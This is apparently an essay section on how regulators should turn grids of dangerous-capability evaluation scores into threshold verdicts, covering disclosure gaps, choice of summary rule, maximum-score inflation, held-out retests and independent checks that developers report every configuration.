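Most academic papers give readers too little information to tell which configuration produced a score. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 of the papers in their audit and could work out which settings applied in 3,052. Only 36 of those 3,052 (1.2%) disclosed every applicable setting. About 72% described the prompting strategy, but among papers on models that can use tools, fewer than 6% disclosed whether the model had access to them. Full disclosure is rising slowly, from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

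Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in the wider audit nevertheless framed their findings as being about AI in general instead of the models tested. To show how much the missing details could matter, they estimated that nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a weaker scaffold, would lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on a software test from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on published scores from the same test, and those steps also switch to older models, so the example illustrates the possible effect but doesn't measure it.

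The audit covers academic work in fields such as medicine, law and education. Developers' own safety reports are more detailed, but the detail is uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the EU chapter's commitments on elicitation. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores over five attempts in weapons-related tests. A regulator comparing such reports may find that each covers a different part of the grid.

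### One grid, two verdicts

Suppose a developer has run the full grid from the previous section, with five prompts, four scaffolds, two temperatures and three checkpoints. Each of the 120 cells covers 70 hacking tasks with five runs per task. The median score is 31%, the 90th percentile is 47% and the highest score is 58%. Seven cells reach the capability threshold of 50%, and all seven use the checkpoint fine-tuned on solved hacking exercises. The best score with the original checkpoint is 44%.

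| Rule | Score that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 31% | Below the threshold |
| 90th percentile | 47% | Below |
| Maximum | 58% | Above |
| Best score for an attacker who can't fine-tune | 44% | Below |
| Best score for an attacker who can fine-tune | 58% | Above |

A developer would probably prefer the median. A reasonable argument for it is that a leaked answer or a scoring fault can push a single cell over the threshold, but would have to affect a large part of the grid to move the median much. However, an attacker can choose the highest-scoring configuration, or one the developer never tested. A developer can also lower the median by adding weak configurations to the grid.

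The 90th percentile would suit a regulator who cares about high scores but distrusts the very highest. Twelve cells lie above it, so one lucky result can't determine the verdict. It also has a natural interpretation, since Polo and colleagues read the 95th percentile of their prompt scores as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. But a percentile still depends on how many weak cells are on the list. In this example, it also doesn't show the most useful fact about the grid, that every cell over the threshold uses the same checkpoint.

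Campaigners for stricter rules and regulators who have to rule out a capability would use the maximum score, because of the asymmetry between success and failure explained in the first section. But this gives the developer a reason to test only a few configurations, so the regulator also has to set a minimum list of configurations or let critics add some.

The remaining rule is closest to the EU commitment to match the people who might misuse the model. The regulator describes an attacker, removes the cells that this attacker couldn't build, and takes the best score among the rest. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, an outside attacker can use only the 40 cells with the original checkpoint, and the model is below the threshold. If the developer publishes the weights, an outside attacker can use all 120 cells, and the model is above the threshold.

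What an attacker can do depends on money as well as access. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at large token budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while scores at small budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else. A regulator can then read each curve of score against budget up to the amount the attacker could afford.

An attacker's means also include the number of attempts they can make, and a cell's average score can hide how much extra attempts help. The Princeton researchers note that two agents with identical accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose two cells both score about 58%. In one, the model solves the same 41 of the 70 tasks every time and never solves the others, while in the other it has a 58% chance on every task. Allowing five attempts doesn't raise the score in the first cell, but in the second it raises the chance of solving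 any given task to 1 − 0.42⁵, or 99%. A regulator would need the results for each task to tell the two cells apart.

This rule is weak because the result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. A developer that assumes a lone amateur will pass more easily than one that assumes a criminal group, and either might overlook that someone could steal the weights. Signatories to the EU chapter have to state which kinds of attacker their security measures should keep out. A regulator could assume that any more capable attacker can get the weights and fine-tune the model.

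The description will also go out of date as computation gets cheaper and scaffolds improve. Signatories must update their report if a material change, such as new tools or more computation, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They generally have to update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

Regulators also have to apply a safety margin for under-elicitation, and a grid of scores provides some evidence of how large it should be. Suppose the best score without fine-tuning was 37% across three scaffolds and rose to 44% with a fourth. A fifth scaffold might add another 7 points, bringing the score to 51%. A regulator who saw only the 44% would lack this evidence and might accept a margin of two or three points.

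For a capability threshold, the most defensible of these rules is to use the best score an attacker has the resources to reach, as long as someone other than the developer describes the attacker. The developer should still report the overall maximum, because that becomes the relevant figure if the weights leak.

### The share of cells above the threshold

Seven cells out of 120 is 5.8%, which a reader could easily mistake for a 6% chance that the model is dangerous. This is the "illusion of probability" described earlier, a term Rohrer and colleagues take from Hall et al.'s (2022) survey of multiverse charts.

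The share would be a probability only if cells were picked from the grid at random, each with an equal chance, but a tester chose the options and attackers will make their own choices. The cells also aren't independent evidence. Each scaffold appears in 30 cells, so a bug in one scaffold can lower the scores in a quarter of the grid and make the low result look well supported.

Even an attacker who did choose at random could try more than once. If all 120 cells were within reach, someone who tried 20 of them would have about a 73% chance of including at least one of the seven. Estimating how likely the model is to cause harm would require evidence that the grid doesn't contain, about who the attackers are, what they would try and how often they would succeed.

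Hall et al. recommend the alternative, which they call a possibilistic reading, in which one justified cell is enough to make a result possible. In psychology, the cells are usually rival estimates of a single effect, so at most one can be exactly right. But if a model solves 31% of the tasks in one configuration of a capability test and 58% in another, both results are facts about the model. The possibilistic reading therefore suits capability tests even better than the studies it came from. Whether anyone could get the model to solve half of the tasks depends on whether at least one cell truly reaches 50%, however many others fall short.

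A developer can still dispute the cell that scored 58%, but it has to identify a problem with that cell, such as a leaked answer or a fine-tuning run that no plausible attacker could afford. The regulator can then check the objection against transcripts and costs, which it can't do if the developer objects only that few cells crossed the threshold.

Rohrer and colleagues call the possibilistic reading "typically unattractive" in research, where journals value confirmation. A regulator has less reason to avoid this reading, because a threshold rule concerns only the top of the range of scores.

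A regulator still needs to check that the highest score in the range is not a product of estimation error. Rohrer and colleagues describe a charting tool, Milliways, that helps readers distinguish variation between specifications from the estimation error within each one. A chart for a regulator should do the same by putting an error bar on every cell, since a model with a true rate of 48% may score 52%. In AI 800-3, NIST proposes a statistical method for estimating such errors. NIST illustrated the method with 22 models on three benchmarks and says that in many cases the method quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

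### Why the highest of 120 scores is too high

Error bars on individual cells don't correct for having picked the highest one. Suppose all 120 cells have the same true success rate of 50%. With 350 runs per cell and equally hard tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 350), or about 2.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 120 scores will on average be 2.57 standard errors above the true rate:

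2.57 × 2.7 ≈ 6.9 points.

The top cell would therefore score about 57% even though it is no better than the others. The excess grows slowly with the number of cells, from about 4 points for 10 to 9 points for 1,000. This excess can also push a model over a threshold. If the true rate were 45% in every cell, the highest score would average about 52%.

In the example grid, the excess is probably smaller, because most cells are too weak to come first by luck. If only the seven cells above the threshold could come first, and they had equal true rates, the expected excess would be about 3.7 points. Subtracting either 3.7 or 6.9 points from 58% leaves a score above 50%. But both corrections make assumptions about the true rates, which the tester doesn't know.

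Retesting the winning configuration on 70 held-out tasks avoids those assumptions. Good luck on the original tasks doesn't carry over to new ones, so the new score will on average equal the configuration's true rate. The retest takes 350 runs, less than 1% of the 42,000 in the grid. Repeating the original tasks would be less useful, because it would remove the luck of individual runs but not the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit those tasks.

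Suppose the configuration scores 53% on the new tasks, above the 50% threshold. This score also has a standard error of 2.7 points. At the usual 5% level, a score must be at least 54.4% to show that the true rate is above 50%, or at most 45.6% to show that it is below, so 53% shows neither. The developer must then add the safeguards if it has to prove that the model is below the threshold, but can release the model without them if the regulator has to prove that it is above. The regulator should therefore decide who has the burden of proof before anyone sees the scores.

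Rerunning only the configuration with the highest score can also understate the highest true rate in the grid, even if the rerun is perfectly accurate, because another configuration may have a higher true rate. Rerunning the top five reduces this risk. The tester should then publish all five new scores, because picking the highest would bring back part of the original problem.

The calculation so far assumes that the cells' errors are independent, but a grid normally uses the same tasks in every cell. If the 70 tasks happen to be unusually easy, all 120 scores go up together, and this doesn't help one cell to beat another. Only the luck that differs between cells inflates the maximum. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two cells and σ is the standard error of each, the expected excess for 120 equal cells is

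2.57 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With σ = 2.7, the excess falls from 6.9 points to 4.9 when ρ is 0.5, and to 3.1 when ρ is 0.8. The error that the cells share still shifts the whole grid up or down, including the median, and the tester can detect it only by using new tasks.

### Checking that no cell is missing

None of these corrections helps if the developer leaves out the highest scores. In the example, removing seven cells would bring the maximum below the threshold but barely change the median.

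One safeguard in the EU chapter seems relevant. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one of the four scaffolds has a bug, five random runs from the grid have a 76% chance of including at least one with that scaffold. If the fault affects only a single cell, the chance of including a run from that cell is only 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 360 for a 95% chance of seeing a run from any particular cell. If the company draws samples only from the results it has reported, asking for more won't reveal a missing cell.

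People with access to the company's systems could do better. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

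To check a grid, these assessors would need the dated list of registered cells, the logs of the test runs and the usage records of the servers that ran the model. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs with the model version, code version and settings, and to tag each log as debugging, development or final test. Suppose the registered grid takes 42,000 runs but the server records show 45,500 runs on the same tasks. The assessors would then have to account for the extra 3,500 runs, which could be debugging or ten unreported cells of 350 runs each. The logs should help them tell which.

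METR's staff at Anthropic, or OpenAI's assessors, could probably confirm that a company had reported every cell of a registered grid if they could see the server records. Confirming that the company had tried nothing else would be much harder. A product team may have tested a better scaffold on different tasks, or a researcher may have used a slightly different checkpoint, and neither would necessarily have labelled the work a capability test.

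The terms of access also affect what assessors can check and publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, which would have to include the server records. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data, and Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

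An assessor could confirm that a grid was complete without disclosing any prompts or scaffold designs. They could report the highest score and state that they had matched all 120 registered cells to logs and found no unexplained runs. Readers would have to trust the assessor, but would no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.

Outside evaluators can also repeat part of the grid. Running 12 randomly chosen cells once per task would take 840 runs and cost $8,400 at $10 each, but it would reveal only errors of about 13 points or more in a given cell. With some exceptions, signatories to the EU chapter must let qualified outside evaluators test their models, with adequate time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. An evaluator could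 therefore use some of its runs to test an unlisted scaffold of its own. If that scaffold beat every score in the grid, the regulator would know that the developer's listed configurations were too weak, even if the developer had reported every cell.
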